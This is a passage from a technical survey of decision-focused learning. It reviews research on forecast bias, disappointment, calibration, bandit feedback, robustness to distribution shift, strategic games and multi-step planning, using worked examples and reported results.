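Wang and Hasuike tried three corrections. Clipping limits forecasts to between −10% and 10%. Rescaling stretches or compresses each month's forecasts to span exactly that range. Partial adjustment leaves the forecasts unchanged but moves the portfolio only a tenth of the way toward the optimizer's choice each month, starting from equal holdings. The table gives results for the Dow stocks with a risk penalty of 20.

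| Method | Monthly turnover | Annual return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 93.4% | 2.6% | 29.3% |
| SPO+ | 95.8% | 0.3% | 34.3% |
| SPO+, clipping | 57.0% | −0.4% | 18.3% |
| SPO+, rescaling | 94.9% | −2.7% | 30.5% |
| SPO+, partial adjustment | 9.6% | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| SPO+, clipping and partial adjustment | 5.8% | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| SPO+, rescaling and partial adjustment | 9.3% | 14.2% | 20.5% |

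Rescaling keeps the ranking of the stocks, so the optimizer makes much the same trades. The rescaled forecasts look realistic but are no better as predictions, because the top stock always gets a forecast of exactly 10% a month, even in a crash. Clipping changes decisions because it creates ties among the stocks with the most extreme forecasts.

Partial adjustment cuts turnover to about a tenth almost by definition. It also spreads the money across choices made over many months, and this diversification could account for the higher returns. A comparison with a portfolio that holds every stock in equal weight would help settle this, but Wang and Hasuike didn't include one.

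Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, looked more closely at which forecasts become inflated. They trained neural networks on daily returns of large American stocks from 2010 to 2024, with a loss that mixed regret and squared error in different proportions. As the weight on regret rose, the models increasingly overestimated the stocks in the portfolio and underestimated the rest. For a portfolio with weights $w_i$, the modeled return exceeds the actual return by

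$$\sum_i w_i(\hat{\mu}_i - \mu_i),$$

so overestimates of the stocks it holds translate directly into disappointment.

The decision-focused portfolios were also as concentrated as the rules allowed. When no stock could exceed a fifth of the portfolio, they held exactly five stocks at every level of risk aversion, while portfolios from models trained on squared error held between 6.1 and 7.5 on average.

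Lee, Bae and colleagues trace the biases to the gradient of the decision loss, which multiplies the forecast errors by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Their derivation assumes no constraints. Without constraints, the gradient vanishes only when the forecasts are correct, so this multiplication alone can't explain overestimates that persist after training. The limit on each holding is a more likely cause. Once a stock has reached its limit, raising its forecast further doesn't change the portfolio or the regret, so minimizing regret doesn't push the forecast back down.

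Calling the biases "features, not flaws" is reasonable if only the optimizer uses the forecasts, but a fund would mislead its clients if it quoted them the modeled return.

Inflation also occurs outside finance. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts on the shortest-path benchmark. A model trained on squared error predicted travel times with roughly the same distribution as the true ones, while models trained with SPO+, the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss and listwise ranking predicted very different distributions.

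### A direct measurement of surprise

Few experiments report the gap between modeled and realized performance. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) reports it for a simulated ride-hailing service that assigns drivers to riders. Drivers don't always take the route the service expects, so they may arrive earlier or later than planned.

Hudson and colleagues define post-decision surprise as the square of the difference between an assignment's true expected cost and its modeled expected cost. It counts both early and late arrivals, and they use "disappointment" for a one-sided version that counts only late ones. In this report's terms, their surprise is the square of the expected disappointment in a given situation.

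One method learns a probability distribution over drivers' preferences from their past routes. It simulates many possible choices and picks an assignment that keeps the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes low. Average surprise, a squared measure of the gap between modeled and realized performance, was 1.6 to 25 times lower than with other methods that also learned distributions. A 25-fold reduction in surprise corresponds to a gap about five times smaller.

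The method also had 2.4 to 114 times less surprise than an assignment based on the drivers' true average preferences. Knowing those averages isn't enough, because a driver with average preferences may take a route that few actual drivers take.

Most of the competing methods had high surprise but little one-sided disappointment, because they planned so cautiously that drivers often arrived early. If Hudson and colleagues had measured only lateness, these methods would have looked much better.

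The method is prediction-focused because it fits the distribution by maximum likelihood and only then optimizes the assignment. The experiment shows that a better description of the uncertainty can narrow the gap. It doesn't test whether training on regret would also narrow it, since none of the compared methods minimized the regret of the assignment.

### Training cost is optimistic too

The training cost is usually too low to quote as a substitute if the modeled cost is unreliable. It comes from real outcomes, but the optimizer's curse also applies to parameters chosen for their low cost on past data.

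*Optimizer's Information Criterion* gives a formula for this bias that covers both kinds of training. Let $h(\theta; \xi)$ be the cost, on observation $\xi$, of the decision that parameters $\theta$ lead to. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that training would find with unlimited data. Then, on average over datasets of size $n$,

$$\text{realized} \approx \text{training} - \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta h(\theta^*; \xi)^\top \mathrm{IF}(\xi)\right].$$

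The influence function $\mathrm{IF}(\xi)$ measures how the fitted parameters shift when observation $\xi$ gets slightly more weight, and the gradient measures how the cost on that observation changes as the parameters shift. For example, a day of very high demand raises the demand estimate and therefore the order, which reduces the penalty on that day. New days did not influence the order, so their costs are higher.

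For decision-focused training without constraints, the correction becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(I^{-1}J)/n$, where $I$ is the curvature of the average cost at $\theta^*$ and $J$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta h\, \nabla_\theta h^\top$. This correction is positive when the cost is convex in the parameters. In general, the correction can be positive or negative, and for prediction-focused training the training cost can be too high.

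The earlier stock-ordering example, where demand has a standard deviation of 20, shows how all three costs can differ. The table shows the formula's results for 50 observations, first with the correct standard deviation and then with an incorrect value of 18.

| Training and assumed deviation | Modeled cost | Training cost | Realized cost | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-focused, 20 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 0.4 |
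| Decision-focused, 20 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-focused, 18 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 4.2 |
| Decision-focused, 18 | 31.6 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 4.5 |

With only 50 observations, decision-focused training has the larger disappointment under either assumption because its estimates are noisier. Its training cost is about 2.1 too low, compared with 0.7 or 0.8 for prediction-focused training.

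With unlimited data but a standard deviation for demand that is too low, disappointment would be 3.5 for decision-focused training and 3.8 for prediction-focused training. Decision-focused training removes the 0.3 that comes from ordering the wrong amount. The remaining 3.5 comes from underestimating how much demand varies, and changing the order quantity cannot correct that.

A variant called Parametric-OIC corrects the modeled cost by adding a term for the noise in the estimated parameters. In the first two rows of the table, this term accounts for all of the disappointment. If the model family is misspecified, the corrected modeled cost still differs from the corrected training cost. In the last two rows they differ by 3 to 4, so the company should replace its demand model before it collects more data.

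#### What the formula requires

The formula requires the cost to be twice differentiable in the parameters almost everywhere and the curvature matrix to be invertible. Training also has to find a nearly exact optimum, and small changes in the parameters must not change which constraints are active. The formula is difficult to apply to large neural networks because the influence of a single observation is hard to estimate reliably when there are many parameters.

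Linear problems such as van routing violate the curvature condition. For some linear programs, *Optimizer's Information Criterion* adds a small entropy penalty that smooths the decision, then subtracts the penalty from the estimated cost. The Variance Gradient Correction of Gupta and colleagues addresses linear problems without this smoothing, but it works only when the size of the errors is known.

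In a simulated portfolio problem with ten assets and 50 observations, the training cost understated the true cost by 0.091 when training chose the ten weights directly to minimize cost. The bias was only 0.030 when a normal model supplied estimates to the optimizer, even though that model was misspecified. The correction estimated both biases to within 0.005, while five-fold cross-validation was off by 0.025 and 0.008, respectively.

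A smaller bias doesn't imply a better decision. In another example from the same paper, with two assets and a misspecified model, decision-focused training found the best possible portfolio in the limit of infinite data. Prediction-focused training did not, even though its training cost was less biased.

The corrected estimate still has random error. In the stock-ordering example with 50 observations, the training cost typically varies by about 4.7 from one dataset to the next, more than twice its bias. The correction is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same data, where the methods share much of the random error. In a test on choosing a limit for portfolio weights, the corrected cost identified the best limit in 65% of 200 trials, and the uncorrected training cost did so in 6%. Ten-fold cross-validation identified it in 63% but took about ten times as long.

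### Learning from noisy costs

Overfitting is a particular problem when training compares each decision with the one that was best in hindsight. Suppose one route always takes 12 minutes, while another takes 8 or 19 with equal odds. The second route is slower on average, but it is the best in hindsight on half the mornings. After five mornings, there is a 19% chance that the second route's average is below 12 minutes. A company that then chose it would have an average travel time of 10.2 minutes or less in the training data, but 13.5 minutes in practice. With 50 mornings, the chance of this mistake is about 3%.

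Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, argue that the usual regret loss biases training toward options with highly variable costs, because these are more often the best in hindsight. They propose three replacements:

- The robust-optimization loss compares the chosen decision with one that would do well even if the recorded costs were off by a limited amount.
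- The top-$k$ loss compares it with the $k$ best decisions for the recorded costs instead of only the best one.
- The nearest-neighbor loss averages the regret over the $k$ most similar past cases, after moving their costs part of the way toward those of the current case.

Averaging over neighbors works because the mean of several similar mornings estimates the expected travel time with less noise than a single morning does. The robust-optimization and top-$k$ losses change only the decision that regret compares against, so they don't change the gradient of regret itself. They affect training through surrogates such as SPO+, whose gradient contains that decision.

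Schutte and colleagues trained linear models with SPO+ and the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss on two simulated problems, the shortest path through a 10-by-10 grid and a tour of 20 stops. With 100 training examples, the new losses had significantly lower test regret in 24 of 36 comparisons and significantly higher regret in none. With 1,000 examples, they did significantly better in 13 and worse in 4. Three of those four were on the shortest-path problem without noise, where the recorded costs were exact.

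The nearest-neighbor loss was the most effective overall. On a scheduling problem with real electricity prices, the new losses usually had the lowest average regret, but only two differences were statistically significant. These results show that less noisy targets improve decisions when data are scarce. Schutte and colleagues report neither training cost nor modeled cost, so it is unknown whether the forecasts also became more realistic.

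### Keeping the forecasts realistic

Adding squared error to the training loss is the simplest way to stop forecasts from drifting. In the portfolio tests of Lee, Bae and colleagues, a mixed loss had the highest Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, in six of eight settings, and pure decision-focused training had the highest in the other two. The best weight on regret ranged from 25% to 75%. Because they compared the weights on the test period, an investor who had to pick one in advance would probably have gained less.

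Mixing squared error with regret doesn't necessarily reduce disappointment. In the $x^2$ example, a mixed loss with almost all its weight on regret gives a line close to the one with slope 2, which is 10 minutes too optimistic. Squared error penalizes errors at every value of $x$, even where the van takes the other route. To reduce disappointment, the loss would need a term for the error in the predicted objective value of the chosen decision.

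In Jeon and colleagues' method, the prediction loss has less influence as training proceeds, so there is less to keep the forecasts from becoming inflated.

Yang and colleagues instead put a hard limit on the drift. Their method, decision-focused fine-tuning, starts with a model that someone has already trained for accuracy. A small neural network then multiplies each forecast $\hat{c}_i$ by a factor that always lies between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$:

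$$\tilde{c}_i = \hat{c}_i\left(1 - \epsilon + 2\epsilon\, s_i(x)\right), \qquad 0 < s_i(x) < 1.$$

Training uses SPO+ to adjust only the functions $s_i$. The original model can be anything that produces forecasts, including a simulation. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a forecast of 10 minutes can become any number between 8 and 12.

Yang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error over $d$ forecasts can rise by at most $\epsilon \lVert \hat{c} \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. When travel times are positive, a similar limit applies to the modeled cost, because any route's total can change by at most a fraction $\epsilon$. But this limit is relative to the original forecast, so any bias in that forecast can remain. Fine-tuning can also add bias. If the original forecast of 10 minutes was correct and fine-tuning lowers it to 8 so that the model chooses the right route, the customer will wait 2 minutes longer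 than promised.

A test of the method used data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The forecasts are conversion rates, which describe how well subsidies work in each city.

| Model | Regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, trained for accuracy | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Trees with fine-tuning | 2.39% | 0.49 |
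| DiDi's simulation | 2.79% | 0.0259 |
| Simulation with fine-tuning | 2.11% | 0.0261 |

The fine-tuned trees matched the regret of SPO+ with less than a quarter of its squared error. The true conversion rates cluster around two levels, a pattern the fine-tuned forecasts preserved, while the SPO+ network's forecasts formed a single cluster. On four synthetic datasets, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, fine-tuning lowered regret by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so the clearest benefit is more realistic forecasts at a similar regret.

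### Making forecasts right for each decision

Calibration addresses disappointment more directly. A forecaster of yes-or-no events is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a theorem that the best way to use calibrated forecasts is to act as if they were correct. The paper measures miscalibration as how much a decision maker loses by taking the forecasts at face value instead of making the best use of them.

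Suppose covering an open van costs 40 and rain would do 100 in damage. Given a 30% forecast, the driver expects 30 in damage and leaves the van uncovered. If it rains on 60% of such days, the expected damage is 60, so the driver loses an average of 20 a day by trusting the forecast instead of covering the van. The average disappointment, which is the gap between realized and predicted damage, is 30. The Calibration Decision Loss is the largest expected loss from trusting the forecast over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

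Full calibration is hard to achieve when a forecast consists of many numbers. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed decision calibration in 2021, which asks only that forecasts give the right average loss for a specified set of decision problems. For the van, a sufficient condition is that the forecast for every road is right on average over all the mornings when the optimizer picks the same route:

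$$\mathbb{E}\left[c - \hat{c} \mid w^*(\hat{c}) = w_j\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every route } w_j.$$

Average disappointment is then zero for each route. The condition also ensures that no other single route would have been faster on average over the mornings in the group, because route $w_j$ has the shortest modeled travel time on each of those mornings and the forecasts are right on average over the group.

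Forecasts can be calibrated without distinguishing one morning from another. A constant forecast of 80 minutes for the $x^2$ route is right on average, so average disappointment is zero. But the van then never takes that route, and average regret is 20 minutes. Calibration and decision-focused training therefore address different problems, and a company may need both.

Combining them takes some care. With the zero-regret line of slope 2, trips on the $x^2$ route take 20 minutes longer than forecast on average. If the company adds 20 minutes to that forecast before the optimizer runs, the line becomes $2x - 2/3$, which is the least-squares line. The van again changes routes too early. Some disappointment also remains, because the van now takes that route on a different set of mornings.

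It is safer to let the optimizer choose with the original forecast and add the 20 minutes only to the time announced to the customer. This leaves regret at zero and removes the average disappointment. Forecasts for individual mornings can still be wrong, and a second model that predicts the chosen trip's duration from the features could do better.

Both corrections need data not used in training, because errors on the training data are usually smaller than errors on new data. Disappointment is easier to measure on new data than regret, because the company needs only the forecast and actual times for the route the van took. If disappointment has a standard deviation of 10 minutes across trips, 100 independent new trips are enough to estimate its average with a standard error of one minute.

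If the company also uses these trips to choose among several models, it needs a separate set of trips to estimate the chosen model's cost without bias.

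## What happens when decisions lead outside the training data?

Decision-focused training needs data on how every alternative would have turned out, because changing the model can change the decision. For example, a courier's updated model may choose a route the van didn't take, and most couriers time only the routes their vans take. Even complete records can be a poor guide if conditions change, other people react to the decision, or the decision leads to new situations.

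### When only the chosen option has a recorded cost

In *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024) train models on records that contain only the features $x$, the past decision $w$ and its total cost $t = c^\top w$. The term "bandit feedback" comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

Linear costs make the problem easier because routes share roads. Suppose the van takes road A or B on the first half of a trip and road C or D on the second half. Trips average 20 minutes on A and C, 25 on A and D, and 22 on B and C. Nobody has driven B followed by D, but that route must take 22 + 25 − 20 = 27 minutes on average.

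This works only if past decisions were varied enough. If the vans had only driven A with C and B with D, the company couldn't work out how long A with D takes. The decisions also need to have varied on every kind of morning, because trips over a bridge in dry weather don't show how long the crossing takes in the rain.

Training data can also be biased if past choices depended on unrecorded information about the costs. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes on half of all mornings and 30 minutes on the other half, when there is a jam. If a company's drivers can see the jam and avoid the road, the company will record only 10-minute trips on a road that averages 20 minutes, however many trips it collects.

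Hu and colleagues estimate the missing costs in three ways. The direct method fits a cost model $g$ to the trip totals by minimizing the squared difference between $t$ and $w^\top g(x)$, then uses its predictions as if they were recorded costs. Inverse spectral weighting needs no cost model. It computes $\Sigma(x)^\dagger w\, t$, where $\Sigma(x)$ is the average of $ww^\top$ over past decisions with features $x$, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse. The doubly robust method starts from the cost model and adds a weighted correction for its error on the recorded trip:

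$$g(x) + \Sigma(x)^\dagger w \left(t - w^\top g(x)\right).$$

Suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes and the vans have used them equally often. Weighting turns a trip on the first route into the estimate (20, 0) and a trip on the second into (0, 24). These average to the correct (10, 12), but each is far off. If a cost model wrongly predicts 11 minutes for both routes, the doubly robust estimates are (9, 11) and (11, 13), which also average to (10, 12) but vary much less.

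Training then uses SPO+ with these estimates in place of the true cost vectors. Hu and colleagues tested this on a grid with 40 roads and 70 possible routes, where past trips followed random routes. The table shows average regret after 1,600 trips, relative to the cost of the best policy. The "too simple" models leave out two of the terms that determine the true costs. The doubly robust results use a version that limits extreme weights.

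| Forecasting model | Cost model used for training | Prediction-focused | SPO+, direct | SPO+, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.35% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Too simple | Correct | 8.34% | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Correct | Too simple | 0.35% | 7.47% | 6.36% |
| Too simple | Too simple | 8.34% | 7.41% | 6.46% |

Prediction-focused training doesn't use a separate cost model, so its results depend only on the forecasting model. Decision-focused training greatly improves a forecasting model that is too simple, but only if the cost model is correct. When both models are too simple, most of the gain disappears, because training then minimizes the wrong costs.

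A company with a correct cost model also has an easy alternative to the decision-focused training that produces the large gain in the second row. It could use that model for its forecasts, which gives a regret of 0.35%. Hu and colleagues recommend a flexible cost model and a simple forecasting model because the simple one makes decision-focused training easier to compute, but that is a good reason only if the company needs such training.

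In simulations by Hu and colleagues, prediction-focused training with correct models had a regret of 0.7% after 1,000 trips when it used the linear structure of routes that share roads, compared with 12.1% when it treated the 70 routes as unrelated options. The patterns were similar when past routes depended on the recorded features. None of these simulations included drivers who react to something the company doesn't record.

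### When conditions change

Complete cost records are still only records of the past. Robust training prepares for change by minimizing the cost under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{B}$ around the training data:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal{B}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim P}\left[\text{cost of } w^*(f_\theta(x)) \text{ under } c\right].$$

The result depends on which distributions the set contains. A common choice limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training data. This lets the worst case give more weight to rare mornings in the records, but it can't include a snowstorm if the records contain none. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move, allow values that aren't in the records, but they are hard to use with neural networks, and the usual approximations can make a model too cautious.

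Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, generate the adverse cases with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. They train it on the real records, then adjust the last 10 of its 500 steps so that the generated cases lead the forecasting model to poor decisions. They keep the cases plausible by penalizing the diffusion model whenever its denoising error on the real records exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. They then train the forecasting model on the generated cases with a decision loss, and repeat the cycle.

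The method was tested on a cloud service that has to reserve computing capacity for a language model before the number of requests is known. Too little capacity lowers the quality of service, and too much wastes energy. All methods were trained on 751 sequences of requests from conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023. The seven test sets included conversations from 2024, programming requests, and mixtures of the two.

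| Decision-focused training | Regret, 2023 conversations | Average over seven test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0% | 36.3% | 68.3% |
| With random noise added to the data | 9.5% | 29.2% | 56.4% |
| With random values set to zero | 9.7% | 27.7% | 52.2% |
| Robust, Kullback-Leibler | 8.0% | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 6.8% | 33.5% | 68.9% |
| Robust, diffusion model | 5.2% | 16.4% | 31.4% |

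The diffusion method more than halved average regret compared with ordinary decision-focused training. It did the same on new conversations from 2023, where conditions had hardly changed, so part of its advantage probably comes from more varied training data.

The decision loss contributed little. When Wen and colleagues replaced it with squared error but kept the generated cases, decision performance was 6.1% worse on average, though slightly better on three of the seven test sets. If changing conditions are a concern, it therefore makes sense to look at the training data before the loss.

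The limit $\epsilon$ must also be chosen carefully. If it is too small, the generated cases stay too close to the records, and if it is too large, the model trains on irrelevant ones. Wen and colleagues chose the value that worked best on average over several validation datasets, which a company can't do if it has no examples of how conditions might change. Training took 82 minutes instead of 35, but the finished model makes decisions as quickly as the others.

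A company can keep updating its model instead of preparing for change in advance. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a decision maker who makes one decision per round, then sees the full cost vector and adjusts the model. Both the features and their relationship to the costs may change between rounds.

Their guarantees compare the average cost over $T$ rounds with that of a benchmark from the same model family. One algorithm refits the model to all past rounds, with some random perturbation, and its benchmark is the best fixed parameters in hindsight. The bound on the gap between the two average costs shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

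Another algorithm reacts mainly to the latest round and competes with parameters that may change every round. Its bound is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1 + P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $P_T$ is the total distance that the near-best parameters move. If they move equally far in every round, $P_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound never shrinks. The guarantee is therefore useful for slow or occasional changes, but it can't prevent a bad decision on the first snowy morning. If the whole model family is poor, the benchmark is poor too.

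Both results assume that near-ties between decisions are rare and that training can find nearly optimal parameters, with any remaining error added to the bound. They also require knowing after each round how every option would have performed, so they don't cover a courier that times only the trips it makes.

In simulations with 5,000 rounds and a linear model far too simple for the task, both algorithms had lower costs than online versions of SPO+ and squared-error training. But the true parameters fluctuated randomly around a fixed average, so the simulations mostly tested how well the algorithms cope with noise, not how well they follow a lasting change.

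### When other people react to the decision

Unlike traffic on a road, which doesn't depend on where one van goes, poachers care where a ranger goes. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that one side uses in a game. Its main setting is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower observes it before responding. Here the ranger is the leader, who forecasts where the elephants will be and commits to a probability of patrolling each place. In the worst case, the poachers know both these probabilities and the elephants' true locations.

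Write $s$ for the true locations, $\hat{s}$ for the forecast and $\alpha(\hat{s})$ for the best plan if the forecast is right. If $BR(\alpha, s)$ is the poachers' best response to a plan, the ranger's realized utility is

$$U\left(\alpha(\hat{s}),\; BR(\alpha(\hat{s}), s),\; s\right).$$

The ranger plans for the response that would follow if the forecast were true, while the poachers respond to the real situation.

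Suppose there are 6 elephants at a large waterhole and 2 at a small one, and the ranger can patrol one waterhole each night. If poachers attack the unguarded waterhole, they gain 1 point per elephant there and the ranger loses the same number. If the ranger catches them, they lose 1 point and the ranger gains 1 point per elephant at that waterhole. The poachers expect the same payoff from either waterhole when the ranger patrols the large one 70% of the time. Below 70% they attack the large waterhole, and above it they attack the small one. Assume they choose the large one at exactly 70%.

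| Forecast | Patrols at the large waterhole | Poachers attack | Ranger's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 (correct) | 70% | Large waterhole | 2.4 |
| 6.2 and 2 | 70.6% | Small waterhole | −0.8 |
| 5 and 2 | 66.7% | Large waterhole | 2.0 |

The second forecast is more accurate than the third but leads to a much worse result, because it moves the plan just past the point where the poachers change their target. Ordinary decision-focused training can fail here too if it treats the poachers' behavior as fixed. If all past attacks were on the large waterhole, training would favor patrolling it every night. The poachers would then attack the small one, and the ranger would lose 2 each night.

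Handina and colleagues prove that less accurate forecasts can lead to better outcomes in games, as they can for a single van choosing a route. They also prove that in some games a wrong forecast leads to a better outcome than a perfect one, which can't happen with the single van.

Suppose two competing companies sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no production costs. If the first company forecasts demand correctly and plans as if both chose their output at the same time, it makes 4 units. Its competitor also makes 4, and each earns 16. If the first company overestimates demand and expects a price of 18 minus total output, it makes 6 units. The competitor knows the real demand and cuts its output to 3, so the first company earns 18 instead of 16.

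The error helps only because the company didn't plan for its competitor's response. A Stackelberg leader plans for that response and would choose 6 units with the correct forecast. No wrong forecast can beat the correct one for such a leader, provided the follower always breaks ties in the leader's favor. But small errors can greatly reduce the leader's payoff, because the best plan often lies at a point where the follower switches to a different response.

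To train for these games, Handina and colleagues alternate between two kinds of updates. One improves accuracy while adding noise to the inputs, which can move the plan past a switching point. The other follows the gradient of the leader's utility while holding the follower's target fixed. After each phase, they keep the new model only if it raises utility on held-out data, where they recalculate the follower's response.

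The tests used two simulated security games with real data. One used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park, and the other used passenger numbers from 123 subway stations in Manhattan. Higher utility is better, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | Elephants: utility | Elephants: prediction error | Subway: utility | Subway: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
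| For accuracy | −0.831 | 0.110 | −13.611 | 0.409 |
| For accuracy, keeping the model with the best utility | −0.785 | 0.118 | −13.160 | 0.559 |
| Utility gradient only | −0.404 | 0.433 | −12.829 | 1.104 |
| Alternating | −0.173 | 0.458 | −12.578 | 0.736 |

Alternating removed about 80% of the ranger's average loss but only 8% of the loss in the subway game. With the utility gradient alone, results in the elephant game varied widely between runs.

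The attackers in both games were computer programs that had access to the true state and always chose the best response. Real poachers may know less, make mistakes or take time to adapt, so a plan tuned to a perfect opponent may not be the best one against them. The setup also assumes that patrols don't affect where the elephants go.

### Planning over many steps

In multi-step planning problems, each action affects the situation for the next one. A van that turns left reaches different streets than one that turns right. If all past vans turned right, a forecasting model can be accurate on every recorded trip and still be badly wrong about the left-turn trip that the planner prefers.

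Planners often use a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training usually minimizes the error of these one-step predictions on recorded data, but the planner uses the model to find actions with a high total reward. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues called this difference "objective mismatch". *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) credits this and related work with recognizing that a world model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, and that training it for accuracy everywhere can lead to worse plans.

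One response is to train the model to predict value, meaning the total future reward, instead of every detail of the next state. For the van, the model must accurately predict the remaining travel time after each turn, but it can ignore the color of the parked cars. VaGraM does this by multiplying each squared prediction error by the squared gradient of the value, so errors that barely affect future rewards add little to the training loss.

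These weights depend on which policy's value is used, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If the planner finds a new policy, different errors may matter. Most value-based methods learn online, so they can correct for this by trying new policies in the real environment and collecting new data, which isn't possible with a fixed set of records. When Amad and van der Schaar adapted VaGraM to fixed records, policies chosen with its models had higher regret than those chosen with accuracy-trained models on all six of their control tasks. The comparison somewhat favored the accuracy-trained models, because their reported results came from the best of five architectures on each task.

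#### Training on the states a plan will visit

Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, extend decision-focused training to problems with many steps by rewriting planning as a linear program. Its variables $y(s, a)$ form the occupancy measure, which records how often the plan expects to be in state $s$ and take action $a$, with later visits discounted:

$$\max_{y \ge 0} \; r^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hy = \gamma.$$

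The vector $r$ contains the rewards, and $\gamma$ contains the probabilities of starting in each state. The matrix $H$ contains the predicted transition probabilities, and the constraints require visits to each state to match the starts and arrivals there.

A wrong prediction can therefore produce visits that can't happen, such as visits to streets beyond a closed bridge. Scoring those visits with the true rewards could make the wrong model look better than the right one. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by minimizing

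$$-r^\top y + \nu^\top(H_{\text{true}}\,y - \gamma) + \rho\,\lVert H_{\text{true}}\,y - \gamma \rVert^2,$$

where $r$ now contains the true rewards. The last two terms correct for visits that violate the true dynamics, using the true problem's dual variables $\nu$ and a penalty weight $\rho$. They prove that no model can have a lower loss than the true one.

The solution changes with the predictions even when the best policy stays the same, so the gradient isn't zero, as it would be in a linear program with fixed constraints. Computing the gradient requires solving a system of equations with one row per state, instead of one per state-action pair. Grouping similar states makes the system even smaller. On an inventory problem with 101 stock levels, the new method trained in 14 minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for an older decision-focused method. Average regret was 39 with the new method,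 45 with the older one and 54 with prediction-focused training, with standard errors between 5 and 8.

A second test used a grid in which a robot has to walk past a cliff without slipping. Most training cases had clear weather, while all the test cases had ice near the middle of the cliff. About one in 18 training cases also had this kind of ice, so the test conditions were rare in training but not new. In one version, regret was 14.8 for prediction-focused training and between 7.2 and 7.9 for the new method with grouped states. The weather features looked the same in both conditions, so the model couldn't tell when there was ice. It probably learned to avoid the edge in general, and the test didn't measure how much this caution would hurt performance in clear weather.

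In both the inventory and cliff problems, training used the true dynamics of every case, as if the company knew where every possible action would have led. There were no records of past behavior that a new policy could depart from.

The third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, did use such records, from 500 runs under another policy. Zhao and colleagues then ran the new policies in the simulation, where they could reach unfamiliar states. Regret was about 3 for the new method, 10 for the older decision-focused method and 45 for the two-stage baseline. But planning included a bonus for imitating the recorded actions, which kept the new policies closer to the data. The baseline also kept its imitation-learned features fixed, so the difference in regret doesn't isolate the effect of training for decisions instead of accuracy.

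#### Ranking policies in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, such as a patient or a factory, that people use to compare policies before trying one. Amad and van der Schaar train such a twin to rank a list of candidate policies correctly.

They first estimate the value of each candidate from recorded data with fitted Q-evaluation. This method learns a function for the total reward that follows each state and action, by requiring it to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the estimated difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, and $\hat{\Delta}_{ij}$ the difference in the twin's simulations, the ranking loss is

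$$1 - \text{average over pairs of } \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right)\tanh\left(\frac{\hat{\Delta}_{ij}}{\alpha}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth version of the sign function, and $\alpha$ determines how smooth. The loss falls when the two differences have the same sign, and pairs of nearly equal policies hardly affect it. In the main experiments, this loss had a weight of 10% and the usual prediction loss had 90%.

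One of their small examples shows how training a twin for accuracy can make it rank policies wrongly. An action $a$ changes the state by $a - a^3$ on average, but the twin can fit only a straight line. If the recorded actions range evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35, because large actions dominate the squared error. The candidate policies use only the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and across these the average change rises with the action. The accuracy-trained twin therefore ranks all three in reverse. Training the twin on the ranking instead gives the line a positive slope, which puts the policies in the correct order.

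Amad and van der Schaar then tested five neural network architectures on six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. The average regret of the chosen policy fell from 4.08 with ordinary training to 1.88, while the squared error of the one-step predictions rose by 17%. The six candidates for each task were snapshots of one policy at different stages of its training. The data came from running those same six, so the results don't show how the twin would rank unfamiliar policies.

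In a simulation of cancer treatment, digital twins were trained with five treatment plans and then compared on 11 new policies, including pulsed chemotherapy and treatments with increasing doses. Regret was 95.9 with ordinary training and 49.3 with the ranking loss, with standard errors of about 18. The rank correlation with the true order rose only from 0.40 to 0.50, so the twin trained with the ranking loss still put many of the new policies in the wrong order.

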